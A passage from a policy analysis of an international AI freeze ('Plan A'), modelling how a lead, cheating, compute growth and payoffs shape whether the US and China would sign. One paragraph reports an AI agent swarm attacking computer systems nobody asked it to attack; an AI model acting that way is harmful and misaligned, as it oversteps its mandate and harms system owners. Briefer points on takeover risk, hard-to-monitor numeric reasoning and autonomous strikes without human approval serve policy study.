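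A lead that is of little use during a freeze could still decide a race that follows it. In the earlier example, each level of AI takes half as long to reach as the one before. Suppose a freeze in place stops the leader at level 1, with the follower six months behind. During the freeze, the gap is less than one level. If both sides restart on the same day, the leader takes four, two and one months to reach the next three levels. It reaches level 4 after seven months, when the follower has only just passed level 1. Under a common ceiling, the follower would have used the freeze to reach level 1 too, and the two would restart even.

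How much the lead is worth therefore depends on how the freeze ends:

- **Both sides restart together.** In Plan A's scenario this happens around 2040. A gap in models matters only if the deal has preserved one.
- **The deal collapses in the open.** Both sides race at once, and the leader starts in front.
- **One side restarts in secret.** The leader's advantage is then the time it has to notice and respond before the other side passes it.
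- **Technology overtakes the limit.** Training that needs a city-sized data centre today might one day need only a university's computers. Many groups could then break the ceiling, and a lead over China would say little about who got there first.

A secret project on hidden chips would probably be slow. The AI Futures Project estimates that a project using the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors might miss would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. A government that wanted to get there sooner would have to use the data centres its rival was inspecting.

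### Less time to catch a cheat

Gan uses the catch-up model described earlier, with a follower six months behind, to calculate how the leader's response time changes during a pause. In this scenario, both sides stop improving their models but keep adding chips, doubling their compute every six months. The follower later resumes work in secret while the leader stays paused.

| Months into the pause when the follower starts cheating | Months it needs to draw level |
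|---|---|
| 0 | 12 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

The capability gap is the same in every row. A follower that starts later catches up faster because it has more chips. In the model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the follower's own research runs twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two. Copying doesn't speed up in this way, so the catch-up time falls by only about half. A follower that had kept pace with the leader without copying would need 6 months to catch up at the start and only 1.7 months after two years.

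Inspections can therefore become too slow even if they detect cheating as quickly as before. Suppose the follower starts cheating a year into the pause, and inspectors take ten months to find out. That would have been fast enough at the start of the pause, when the leader was twelve months ahead. But by the time inspectors discover this cheating, the follower has been ahead for more than a month.

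More compute also helps the leader. The progress a leader at full speed would make in its first twelve months takes seven months if it starts a year into the pause, and 3.9 months if it starts after two years. On these figures, the leader's ability to pull away grows faster than the follower's ability to catch up.

### A cheat that still finishes second

Gan also runs a case in which the leader does nothing about the cheating. The pause begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and lasts 36 months. The follower cheats from the first day, catches up after 12 months and moves ahead. The leader restarts on schedule in month 36. In month 39.6, the leader still becomes the first to reach the end of the model's scale, which is AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

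The leader's compute grew 64-fold while it waited, which made its research eight times as fast. It covers in 3.6 months what would have taken 18 months at the start. Once the follower is in front, it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's speed. By Gan's equations, the follower would finish in about month 45, even though it could copy again once the leader had passed it.

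The result depends on the follower being that slow. A follower six months behind that matched the leader's old pace through its own research would finish in month 24, a year before the leader restarted.

What the follower can do while it is ahead also matters. Under the same equations, the follower is ahead from month 12 until about month 38, more than two years. It could use the better model to break into the leader's networks, or threaten to use it in a crisis. Gan accepts that cheating is decisive in this example only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, because the leader still finishes first.

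### A race hundreds of times faster

Plan A's deal lasts about ten years, and compute grows throughout. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (Forethought, July 2026), Tom Davidson compares this to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with dry wood. If the fire ever gets in, it will spread much faster than it would have before.

Davidson's arithmetic uses the AI Futures Project's own figures:

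1. From 2030 to 2033, compute grows about fivefold a year. Three years of that give a factor of 125, or roughly 100.
2. One more year at that pace gives a factor of 5, and six years of slower growth, at about 1.6 times a year, give a factor of 16. Together they make 80, which is again roughly 100.
3. Ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so it makes the explosion 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast. Two hundredfold increases make it 25 × 25 = 625 times as fast, which Davidson rounds to 600.

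The table applies these speeds to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

| When the deal breaks down | Compute compared with 2030 | Length of the explosion | Share of it that a one-day head start covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | the same | 12 months | 0.3% |
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 7% |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 15 hours | all of it |

If both sides restarted at the same moment, the higher speed would not change the value of a lead in models. Ground that took six months to cover in 2030 would take about seven hours in 2040, but it would still be half of the race. The higher speed would, however, make a head start in time more valuable. A government needs days to notice a breach, agree on what it means and decide what to do, and more chips would not shorten that much. A three-day delay that would hardly have mattered in 2030 could lose a country the race in 2040, even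 if it had the better model when the deal broke down.

The longer compute grows during a freeze, the more the advantage depends on who breaks the freeze first rather than who was ahead when it began. Each side would know this, and might break the freeze only because it feared that the other was about to.

These speeds are probably too high, because adding chips can't shorten some steps in research. If such steps made up a tenth of the original year, the explosion would last about 50 days in 2033 and 37 days in 2040. Gan's square-root rule gives about five weeks in 2033 and under four days in 2040. A few days' head start would still be worth far more than in 2030, but under the one-tenth assumption it would no longer be decisive.

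Banned algorithms add to the problem. Under Plan A, companies publish their new algorithms, and the participating countries ban those they consider too dangerous to use. A country that left the deal could start using all the banned algorithms almost immediately. Each year, more countries and companies would also have enough chips to try this.

### What Plan A leaves the leader with

Davidson's other large worry is that the plan would strengthen China. China would catch up in software because the algorithms are public, and it would come much closer in chips. The plan also gives each country a reserve of compute in storage, split in the same proportions as compute was before the deal.

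| | United States | China | Others | American compute for each unit in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working compute in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% | 1.75 |
| Reserve | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10 |

Under the rule that ten times the compute gives five times the speed, a 10 to 1 lead in compute would let American AI improve itself five times as fast as Chinese AI. A 1.75 to 1 lead would make it only about 1.5 times as fast. The United States and the other countries together would have four times China's compute, so the United States would do better if they sided with it, but they could choose not to.

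According to Forethought's essay, it is very plausible that China would end up dominant if the deal collapsed and a race followed, given China's industrial strength. Davidson still calls this objection "far from decisive", because the plan lowers the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination.

Plan A deliberately gives up the lead in models, which also means losing most of the lead in chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says one of the plan's principles is to let other companies and countries reach the frontier, so that no small group controls all of the most capable AI. He explained this in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

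Kokotajlo also concedes that a race would run faster after the deal than before it, with perhaps ten or a hundred times the compute. The plan is to make this growth in compute reversible. If the deal broke down, the two sides would destroy the data centres built since it began, and things would "kind of return to the pre-deal status quo".

Under the plan's "mutually assured compute destruction", the United States would put nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada, within America's. The chips would also need a regular coded message from the rival country to keep running. If China detected an American violation, it would stop the messages and destroy the data centres in Mongolia, and the United States could do the same to China.

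If both sides carried out the threat, only the reserves would be left, and the United States would have its tenfold advantage in chips again. But it would not regain its full lead, because China would keep the published algorithms and, most likely, its progress in making chips.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Plan A needs China to destroy American data centres even though it would lose its own as a result. Davidson doubts that China would do this. Mutually assured destruction with nuclear weapons works because neither side attacks, and the same logic would lead China to leave American data centres alone.

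If the United States cheats and China finds out and carries out its threat, both countries will lose their data centres. The attacks would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, because the cheat could otherwise rebuild quickly. China would not improve its chances in the race, since the United States might already have copied its new model to a safe place, and China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. China would act only if it was convinced that a fast intelligence explosion threatened everyone, and that conviction could fade as presidents and public opinion change.

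If China cheats instead, destruction would raise America's advantage in chips from 1.75:1 to 10:1. The American threat is therefore somewhat easier to believe than the Chinese one, although carrying it out would still wreck the American economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia has already persuaded Washington to lift export controls on some of its chips, and the pressure against destroying most of the economy would be far greater.

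Even a determined government might act too slowly. If it took days to respond, the intelligence explosion could already be over, and the cheat might have disabled the shutdown mechanism or sent troops to guard its data centres. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb a violator's data centres without waiting for human approval. That would prevent hesitation, but a false alarm could then lead the systems to destroy much of the world economy before anyone had checked it.

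False alarms are a serious possibility. In an exchange with the AI Futures Project, a critic of the plan notes that radar can detect a missile launch, while the sign of an AI breakout might be a disputed judgment by experts. A country might also carry out the threat when nobody had cheated. China, for example, could gain by destroying both countries' data centres if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's. Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that such exposed data centres could invite a pre-emptive attack. Unlike submarines carrying nuclear missiles, a data centre in Mongolia can't survive a first strike and hit back.

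Under Kokotajlo's answer, the leader could recover its old position in chips only if somebody carries out the threat. If nobody does, the United States enters the new race with less than twice China's compute and no software advantage.

### Stopping the chip factories instead

Davidson's alternative is to ban new chip factories and data centres and let AI improve slowly through better software. The existing chips would keep running.

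The comparison below starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute. The first two rows assume a freeze in which neither side's models improve. The middle row assumes both countries' compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model.

| During the freeze | American compute for each unit in China | Time China needs to catch up | Speed of a later race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody adds chips | stays at 10 | stays the same | stays the same |
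| Both add chips at the same rate | stays at 10 | falls from 12 months to 5.7 in two years | doubles every year |
| Plan A | falls to 1.75 | none, since the models are equal | 25 times as fast by 2033, 600 times by 2040 |

A halt to chip production best preserves the leader's position as it was when the freeze began. The follower can't catch up by making more chips, and the leader's warning time doesn't shrink. A halt would also be fairly easy to verify. Barnett observes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so new production is much easier to track than chips already sold. But a halt would reward whoever had bought the most chips beforehand, and Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile them.

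Software progress is harder to stop than hardware growth. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of AI 3- to 60-fold each year. Even at the lowest rate, ten years of progress would cut it about 59,000-fold, more than the 10,000-fold growth in chips under Plan A. Algorithms would improve more slowly without new chips for experiments, but halting chip production would not keep a later race slow unless governments also restricted research. Barnett considers the spread of hardware difficult to reverse and algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

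Better software also leaks, so Davidson's alternative would erode the lead in models while protecting the lead in chips. Davidson proposes to limit the leaks with stronger security and methods that work only on very large clusters or particular chips, which would also help the leader keep its software advantage.

The main argument against the alternative, holding back chips first, is that it may be less safe. With more compute, developers can build larger models that reason in words people can read. Progress through software alone may push them towards models that reason in strings of numbers, which are much harder to monitor. Davidson is unsure which path is safer but leans towards holding back chips first, because governments could always allow more later, while few would agree to tear down thousands of data centres once companies had built them.

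An American government that cared only about winning a later race might prefer the middle row of the table. If export controls held, it would keep its tenfold advantage and could resume development at full speed when the freeze ended, as the leader does in Gan's example. But it would have to detect Chinese cheating faster each year, and it would depend on China's own research staying slow.

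## How does the value of the lead change each side's reasons to accept a freeze?

A freeze on terms that suited the United States would still need China's agreement. Plan A would give China access to the algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the frontier. In a July 2026 critique of the plan, the newsletter writer Dave Friedman argued that these concessions would attract Beijing but are also the ones Washington would be most likely to reject. A deal that kept a decisive American advantage would fail because Beijing would see it as "technologically enforced containment".

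It is hard to persuade Washington to accept a common ceiling, or Beijing to accept a freeze in place. Better inspections wouldn't solve this, because a government that dislikes its share of a deal has no reason to sign, even if it is certain that nobody will cheat.

How serious the problem is depends on what each government expects to get from a race instead.

### Comparing a freeze with a race

Gan compares the two with a pair of formulas. To a country that joins it, a freeze is worth

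(1 − p₀)(Y + sZ) − d

and a race is worth

(1 − p₂)(Y + sZ) − c

Here p₀ is the chance of catastrophe if neither country advances, and p₂ is the chance if both do. Y is the value a country puts on survival, Z is the extra value of complete strategic control, and s is the country's share of that control. Pausing reduces a country's payoff by d, and developing AI reduces it by c. These reductions still apply after a catastrophe, which eliminates both Y and Z.

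Gan's example sets Y = 1, Z = 4, s = 50 per cent, p₀ = 10 per cent, p₂ = 40 per cent, c = 0.8 and d = 0.2 for both countries. The freeze is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, and the race is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. Of the 1.5 difference, 0.9 comes from lower risk and 0.6 from lower development costs. Gan says that no evidence guides the choice of Y and Z, so the example illustrates how the considerations fit together and does not describe any government's beliefs.

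The share s is the same in both formulas. A country that expects 80 per cent of control from a race also gets 80 per cent in the freeze, so it gives up no control by signing. Friedman's problem can't arise under that assumption.

### When signing changes the share

The calculations from here on build on Gan's formulas and let the share differ between the freeze and the race. They are illustrative, not Gan's own results, and keep Gan's other values unless otherwise stated.

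If a leader expects 80 per cent of control from a race, a freeze that ends with the two sides equal is still worth 2.5 to it, while the race is worth 4.2 × (1 − p₂) − 0.8. These values are equal when p₂ is about 21 per cent, so the leader signs only if it thinks a race is more dangerous than that.

If a follower expects 40 per cent of control from a race and 20 per cent from a freeze, the freeze is worth 0.9 × 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.42 to it and the race is worth 2.6 × (1 − p₂) − 0.8. It accepts the freeze only if it puts p₂ above about 15 per cent.

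The two expectations add up to 120 per cent, so at least one country is wrong. This is quite realistic, since rivals often both expect to do well.

If the two governments agree about the risk of a race, three things can happen:

- **Below 15 per cent:** the leader refuses an equal freeze and the follower refuses an unequal one. This is Friedman's dilemma.
- **Between 15 and 21 per cent:** both would sign a freeze that keeps the lead, but the leader would refuse an equal one.
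- **Above 21 per cent:** both would sign either.

A government therefore has reason to give up more of its lead the more dangerous it thinks a race would be. If the governments disagree about the danger, the more worried one has to make the concessions. A leader that puts the risk at 25 per cent and a follower that puts it at 12 per cent could agree on an equal freeze but not on an 80–20 one. This gives both governments a reason to understate their worry.

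The value of control matters just as much. The table keeps everything else the same and changes only Z.

| Value of complete control (survival = 1) | Leader accepts an equal freeze if it puts the race risk above | Follower accepts a 20% share if it puts the race risk above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any level | any level |
| 4 | 21% | 15% |
| 10 | 33% | 34% |
| 40 | 41% | 49% |

"Any level" means any race riskier than the freeze, which carries a 10 per cent risk in this example. Both sides sign if control is worth no more than survival, but if it is worth forty times as much, they sign only if they think a race carries a risk close to 50 per cent.

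People who expect a huge prize from winning may also have to expect a large risk. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to sweep aside manufacturing, alliances and every other source of strength. In the formula, an AI that makes Z very large probably makes p₂ larger too. People who agree that AI will be very powerful still disagree about whether the risk rises fast enough to cancel the attraction of the prize.

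### What Americans say they would give up

Scher and colleagues, at one end of the range, concede that the United States would lose its lead under their draft agreement. They would sign anyway because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable. Their position depends partly on how they judge the risk and partly on what they value. If the leader in the example values survival ten times as much as complete control, instead of a quarter as much (Y is 40 and Z is 4), it accepts an equal freeze once it puts the race risk above 11 per cent, which is barely more than the risk of the freeze.

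Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes both the risk and the lead seriously. In an earlier ChinaTalk interview, he said it would make complete sense for both sides to keep pushing AI forward, given its economic and military value, unless there was very strong evidence of danger. By September 2026, he thought the evidence was strong enough to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons: AI had become much better at building its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

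Amodei's estimate of p₂ had gone up, but he did not offer to give up any of the lead in return. He writes in his essay that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He proposes that companies admit outside evaluators and that democracies agree on limits, then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asks Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad.

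Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He still wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". In December he said he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, Fox Business). These statements are compatible if he thinks such a freeze is desirable but unlikely.

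Amodei's position makes sense if the United States would lose little by slowing down. Parrack argues that it would lose little, because its main advantage is in compute. But for the same reason, chips are the concession that Americans are least willing to offer. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In its paper on 2028, Anthropic says the task now is largely to avoid squandering the advantage that democracies already have.

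People at the other end of the range think that any slowdown risks losing everything. In the Washington Post column *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) compares the AI race with the nuclear arms race and concludes that losing the AI race would be more dangerous. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have built more. Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, says in a podcast quoted in the column that AI is different because better AI builds better AI. If your country falls behind, it may be "impossible for you to ever catch up".

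This argument from self-improvement is a good one against stopping alone but, like others of its kind, it is much weaker if both sides keep to a ceiling. It can even be an argument for signing. If the winner takes all the control and keeps it for good, the leader's 80 per cent share amounts to an 80 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of permanent defeat. A cautious government might well accept a lower chance of winning to remove the risk of permanent defeat. Someone who expects China to cheat would still object, because a secret Chinese programme might win after the United States had stopped competing.

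American officials have mostly talked about keeping the lead. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories to be accountable for what they build but also stressed staying ahead. Neither was responding to a detailed proposal for a mutual freeze, so their remarks don't show what terms they would refuse.

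Even a president who wanted a deal could not deliver it alone. Friedman points out that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, that Congress controls the money and that a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. The lead may be worth more to a company than to the country, because an American laboratory would lose sales to an equally good Chinese model, while American businesses that used the cheaper model would gain.

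### How the offer looks from Beijing

In theory, China should favour a common ceiling. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A says Beijing would share Washington's fears about AI and would have an extra reason to sign, because China is currently losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie.

The Chinese reaction to Amodei's September essay was hostile. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological ...". The state-run Global Times quoted Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer, who objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

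Two days later, Qi collected similar views for the same newspaper. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, thought American companies wanted everyone else to slow down because staying ahead had become harder, and that none of them would really slow down themselves. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, blamed zero-sum thinking in Washington and called for coordination between the major economies.

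Friedman's argument predicts these reactions to terms that keep the lead. They are weaker evidence of how a common ceiling would be received, because Amodei didn't offer one. A state-run newspaper also chooses which experts to quote, and its articles are not a negotiating position. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was milder. He warned against fear-mongering and confrontation but also called on all sides to develop AI openly and for everyone's benefit, which doesn't rule out talks.

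The Global Times article also suggests that China might not think it is losing. It cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had narrowed to 2.7 per cent. In the illustration, a follower that expects only 20 per cent of control from a race will accept a freeze that leaves it with 20 per cent, whatever the risk. A follower that expects 40 per cent will accept the same freeze only if it puts the risk above 15 per cent, and one that expects an even race only if it puts the risk above 26 per cent. Each strong Chinese model probably makes Beijing a little less willing to accept a freeze in place and reduces what Washington would give up by accepting a tie.

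Friedman adds that Chinese leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that they share with foreigners, a possibility the formula does not account well for. The Communist Party regards technological self-reliance as essential to its security and sees AI as a way to manage social stability. Beijing could therefore see serious drawbacks in a deal that opened Chinese laboratories to American inspectors, even if it gave China full equality in models.

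### Terms between containment and a tie

The dilemma is worst when the leader must either keep its whole lead or give it all up. The table shows the cases in between, again assuming that the leader expects 80 per cent of control from a race and the follower expects 40.

| Leader's and follower's share under the freeze | Leader signs if it puts the race risk above | Follower signs if it puts the race risk above |
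|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 21% | any level |
| 60% and 40% | 13% | any level |
| 70% and 30% | any level | any level |
| 80% and 20% | any level | 15% |
| 90% and 10% | any level | 28% |

At 70–30, both sides get less control than they expect from a race, but the lower risk and the money saved make up for it. But if the leader expected 95 per cent of control and the follower 60, no division would satisfy both unless they put the race risk at about 20 per cent or more.

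Negotiators can't write "70 per cent of control" into a treaty, but they could choose how high to set the ceiling. If a frozen lead in today's models is worth as little as the economic and military evidence suggests, a freeze in place near today's level would leave China with much more than 20 per cent of control. China would keep its factories, its nuclear weapons and most of its influence. A low ceiling therefore makes a freeze in place easier for Beijing to accept. It does less to persuade Washington, which would mainly be giving up the much larger lead it hopes to win in an unlimited race.

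A freeze could also let each side stay ahead in something different, as SALT I did with launchers and warheads. An AI version might let China catch up in models while the United States keeps its advantage in chips. Amodei's combination of pacing and export controls is a step towards this, but it doesn't include a promise to let China catch up, which is what Beijing would want most.

### What each side could offer

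Sharing the use of its models might be the smallest concession the United States could make. Plan A would make its AI available to everyone in the world. If American companies let Chinese customers use their models over the internet, Chinese businesses would get much of the economic benefit while the weights stayed in America. The companies would lose some security, because wider access would make distillation easier. China would have to send its queries to American servers and trust Washington not to cut it off. In June 2026 an American order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, so Beijing would have good reason to doubt a promise of permanent access.

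Chips would be worth much more to China because it could keep them. Friedman suggests conditional relief from export controls as one of several modest steps. In return, China could let inspectors into the data centres that received the chips, so Washington would know more about what China was doing. But the United States can't take back a chip it has sold. Renting Chinese companies time in foreign data centres would be easier to reverse, though Amodei wants to stop such rentals. Plan A goes much further and gives up most of the American lead in chips.

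The leader could also compensate the follower for accepting a freeze. Suppose both sides put the race risk at 12 per cent under the 80–20 freeze. The follower values the freeze at 1.42 and the race at 1.49, so it refuses. The leader values the freeze at 3.58 and the race at 2.90, a gain of 0.68. It could give the follower 0.07 to make up the difference and still keep nearly nine-tenths of that gain.

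A payment would be less convincing if the follower depended on it year after year, since the leader could stop paying once it had what it wanted. China would probably prefer something it could keep, such as chips or technology, but these are the things Washington is most reluctant to give up.

Other countries would also want something in return for accepting a freeze. Scher and colleagues estimate that a deal between the United States and China alone would last only a couple of years before the next developer caught up. They suggest offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions for those that still refused. In Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten, these countries get data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth from AI. Friedman doubts that this would be as easy as the plan suggests, because countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and the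 Netherlands have bargaining power and would use it.

### Whether the terms would hold

Each side might still do better by cheating after it signs. Gan assumes that if one country advances in secret and the other doesn't respond in time, the cheating country gains complete control, with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. In Gan's example, cheating is then worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2, against 2.5 for keeping the agreement. If the other side finds out in time, both race and the cheating country gets only 1.0. Inspections deter cheating when the chance of timely discovery is at least 32 per cent, because the expected value of cheating is then no more than 2.5.

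A country with a smaller share has less to lose and more to gain by cheating. The next table applies Gan's method to the divisions above, with the race risk set back to Gan's 40 per cent.

| Leader's and follower's share under the freeze | Chance of timely discovery needed to deter the leader | Chance needed to deter the follower |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 47% | 29% |
| 60% and 40% | 23% | 43% |
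| 70% and 30% | none | 58% |
| 80% and 20% | none | 73% |

A freeze that keeps the whole American lead would give China a strong reason to cheat, so inspectors would have to be much better at detecting violations. A larger lead written into the agreement might therefore be less secure for Washington. In this example, the 70–30 division is the easiest to sign but is harder to police than 60–40.

Gan's own results show the same effect when each side's share of control is the same in the freeze as in the race. Inspections have to work faster as both sides' compute grows, so they cost more. The agreement is worth its cost for 18.9 months if each side has half of the control, but for only 10.8 months if the leader has 55 per cent and 2.9 months if the leader has 60 per cent.

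Giving China extra chips could make this worse. A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up much sooner, and in Gan's model, deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement with such a follower can't begin at the original cost of inspections, but it can at half that cost. Chips might persuade China to sign while leaving the United States too little time to respond if China cheated. Giving China access to models over the internet has less of this problem, because China could not run a large secret project on someone else's servers.

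Some terms would make a freeze more acceptable without changing the lead. Gan considers an agreement in which both countries do the same amount of safety research, verified by inspectors. If this cuts the risk of the freeze from 10 per cent to 6.8 per cent, the freeze becomes more attractive and the agreement lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9. The leader in the earlier illustration would also accept a tie at a risk of about 19 per cent instead of 21. The leader would have to share some of its safety methods, and a few of them might also help the follower build better models.

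Halving the cost of inspections would help more, extending Gan's agreement to 31.8 months. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify limits. But inspections could also expose military projects or commercial secrets to auditors, a risk Gan's model leaves out. Both governments would give up some secrecy, and this would probably be a larger sacrifice for China, which Friedman thinks is poorly suited to independent audits and disclosure.

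Fear of a race makes governments more willing to sign an agreement, but too much fear can make the agreement impossible to enforce. Enforcement depends on a side that catches the other cheating being willing to restart its own programme. In Gan's example that side is willing, because it values a race at 1.0 and doing nothing at 0.6. If it puts the race risk above about 53 per cent and the other values stay the same, it would rather let the cheat win than race, and a cheat that knew this would not be deterred by the chance of being caught.

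Friedman would start with steps that don't require the two governments to agree on who should be ahead, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for catastrophic abilities and human control over nuclear decisions. Amodei notes in his November essay that the White House has already taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Larger concessions could follow, and Friedman wants them to be reversible, with formal withdrawal periods. Reversible concessions would suit a country unsure what its lead is worth, because it could give up a little of the lead and see what it lost.
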